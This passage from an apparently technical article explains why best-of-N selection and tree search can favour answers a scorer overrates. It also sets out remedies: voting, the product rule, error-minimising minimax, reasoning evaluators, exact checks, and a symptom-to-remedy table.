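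Voting among answers takes into account how often the base model reaches each one. As N grows, a majority vote settles on the base model's most common final answer, so a rare answer that the scorer overrates cannot win by appearing once. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores of matching answers, settles on the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. If the right answer makes up 30% of the candidates and scores 0.9 on average, its product is 0.27, compared with 0.01 for a misleading answer that makes up 1% and scores 1.0.

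Majority voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer appears in 30% of samples and a particular wrong answer in 35%, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a majority vote over many samples is almost never right. So more sampling can make the output worse even without a scorer. A correct answer that appears only once in thousands of samples also loses the vote, which helps explain why Brown and colleagues found little improvement beyond 100 samples. Voting works best for short answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, and is difficult to apply to essays.

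### Change how a tree combines its scores

Minimax keeps only one of the values below each position. The product rule, an alternative that Nau studied in the 1980s, treats the scores as independent probabilities of winning. If Max has moves with winning probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the position is worth

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…,

and at Min's turn it is worth the product p₁·p₂·…. Suppose one position offers Max two moves scored 0.6, and another offers moves scored 0.7 and 0.1. Minimax values the positions at 0.6 and 0.7, but the product rule values them at 0.84 and 0.73. It prefers the position with a spare good move, which still wins if the scorer has misjudged one of the two.

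Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (1985), in *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, compared the rules on 1,600 boards of the board-splitting game, with ten moves per game. They played each board twice so that each rule moved first once. The table shows how often each alternative beat minimax, counting only the boards where one rule won both games. The average rule lies between minimax and the product rule.

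| Search depth | Product rule | Average rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.9% | 56.6% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| 4 | 55.9% | 63.7% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| 6 | 61.4% | 73.3% |
| 7 | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 77.4% |

The alternatives did best in deep searches, where minimax is most likely to be pathological in this game. The differences were much smaller in the incremental version of the game, where neighbouring squares have related values. The paper also cites an experiment in which minimax clearly beat both alternatives at Othello.

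In kalah, whether minimax or the product rule plays better depends heavily on the game's rules. Chi and Nau (1986), in *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, found that the product rule won at four of six search depths in a small version of kalah. When they let the game continue after a player ran out of moves, minimax won at five of the six. When they instead removed the rule that sometimes gives a player another turn, the product rule won at all six.

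Chi and Nau explain the pattern by how often the scorer misorders moves. They took pairs of moves in which the higher-scored one loses and measured how often the other wins. This rate was 23% in the variant that favored minimax, 26% in ordinary kalah and 30% in the variant that favored the product rule. The order of these rates fits their theory, but three similar games are a small test of it.

Error-minimising minimax instead decides at each position whether to use the result of deeper search (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009, *Error Minimizing Minimax*). The algorithm stores an estimated chance of error with every value. When the scorer's direct evaluation of a position disagrees with the value from deeper search, it uses the one with the lower estimated chance of error.

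For example, suppose the scorer is wrong 10% of the time. If both of Min's moves from a position look like wins for Max, at least one of those judgements is wrong with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Scoring the position directly has an error of only 10%, so the algorithm keeps the direct score. At a second position, one of Min's moves looks winning for Min and the other looks losing. The value backed up from those moves is wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, so the algorithm keeps the backed-up value. If Max chooses between these two positions, the estimated error at the top is 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1%, compared with 17.3% for ordinary minimax.

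This algorithm made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at depth 7 in Zuckerman and colleagues' later test on 5,000 board-splitting games, where the scorer was wrong 20% of the time. The two performed about equally in the incremental game, where the scorer counted winning squares. In simplified kalah, after the researchers chose an error rate by trial and error, the algorithm won more games than minimax at every depth tested.

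Wilson and colleagues found that the product rule became pathological on the original game when the scorer's errors were random, while their own algorithm did not. With the counting scorer, the product rule did slightly better. Both methods assume that errors are independent. Both also need the value of every position, so they cannot use alpha-beta pruning, which lets minimax skip moves that cannot affect its choice. In a game without pathology, minimax could use the time saved to search deeper.

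In language-model search, the product rule would estimate the chance that at least one continuation of a step succeeds. This estimate is useful if a reliable checker can later identify the successful continuation. Without a reliable checker, it overstates the chance that the user receives a correct answer, and the error grows when continuations share a mistake.

A text version of error-minimising minimax would keep a step's own score unless looking ahead gave a more accurate one, but it could not simply copy the formula from games. Suppose a scorer is wrong about 10% of continuations, and only one of a step's four continuations looks good. The game formula gives a 7% chance that the step is really bad. But if only 1% of continuations are good, Bayes' rule gives a chance of about 91%, because most continuations that look good are actually bad. The text version would need to know how often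 continuations are good, as well as the scorer's error rate. These ideas are extrapolated from games. The tested remedy for language-model tree search is to divide the simulations differently, as Sequential Halving did on GSM8K.

### Spend the computation on scoring

A scorer that reasons before it judges uses more compute per candidate, so the same amount of compute covers fewer candidates. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested this tradeoff. A reasoning model rated each step of an answer separately, then rated the answer as a whole. The final score was the average of the combined step rating and the overall rating.

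Choosing among eight answers with these evaluators beat choosing among 64 with conventional scorers by 4.3% to 6.6%, with a similar amount of computation. The test covered three base models and seven sets of problems in mathematics, programming and science. The advantage was especially large in programming, where conventional scorers got worse as the number of answers grew. Many of those scorers were trained only on mathematics.

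The evaluators were more accurate when they judged each step separately. The paper measured how well they found the first mistake in a mathematical solution, with a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed mistakes and false alarms. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model without special training as a scorer, got 74.5 when it judged all the steps at once and 79.3 when it judged them one by one. A process reward model more than twice its size got 78.3. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements of each step raised QwQ-32B's score to 82.0.

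The answers had about ten steps on average, so eight candidates required almost 90 judgements. The paper concludes that reasoning evaluators suffer less from overoptimisation, but it tested them only up to N = 8, compared with N = 64 for the conventional scorers, so it could have missed a turning point beyond eight. Drawing fewer candidates also lowers coverage, so this remedy suits problems where the base model often finds a correct answer but the scorer fails to select it.

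### Use an exact check

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct. If the program never accepts a wrong answer, further attempts cannot replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and accuracy rises with coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct.

Software tests only approximate this. In Stroebl and colleagues' model of hard programming tasks, an attempt is correct 13% of the time and the tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs. Only 37% of accepted programs are correct, however many attempts the system makes. If better tests accepted 5% of the wrong programs, 75% of accepted programs would be correct, and at 1% it would be 94%. Writing more tests can therefore help far more than generating more programs.

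A proof checker comes much closer to an exact check, because it verifies every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Several AI results in mathematics in late 2026 came with proofs written for the checker Lean. Unless the checker has faults, such a search has almost no scoring noise, and trying more proofs of a fixed statement does not make an invalid proof more likely to pass.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. If someone translates Beth's problem into a formal statement with 4 × 12 cookies, a checker will accept a valid proof that each person gets 3. Someone who understands the problem has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but does not need to read the proof.

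It also helps to choose the formal statement before the search begins. Suppose a system can write its own formal versions of a problem, and 1% of them are wrong but easy to prove. A set of 100 versions will contain at least one of these 63% of the time. If the system returns whichever version it proves first, the search again favors errors, even though every proof is valid.

### Where to start

| Symptom | First remedy |
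|---|---|
| Quality peaks and then falls as N grows | Use the N at the measured peak |
| Accuracy falls on hard questions while the average rises | Set a smaller N for hard questions, if they can be recognised in advance |
| The best N varies too much between prompts to set in advance | Try soft best-of-N or InferenceTimePessimism, tuned on labelled answers |
| Winning answers look unlike the base model's usual ones | Penalise unfamiliar answers, and test the penalty alone |
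| A second scorer rates many of the winners poorly | Use the lower of the two scores |
| The right answer is common among the candidates but seldom wins | Vote among the final answers |
| Coverage is high, but the right answer is too rare to win a vote | Draw fewer candidates and spend more computation on judging each one |
| Beam search discards openings that could still succeed | Finish the answers before scoring them |
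| MCTS gives most of its visits to a few steps too early | Divide the simulations with Sequential Halving |
| Minimax chooses worse moves at greater depth | Use a shallower search, then test error-minimising minimax |
| Wrong programs pass the tests | Add tests before adding attempts |
| A valid proof establishes the wrong claim | Correct the formal statement and fix it before searching again |
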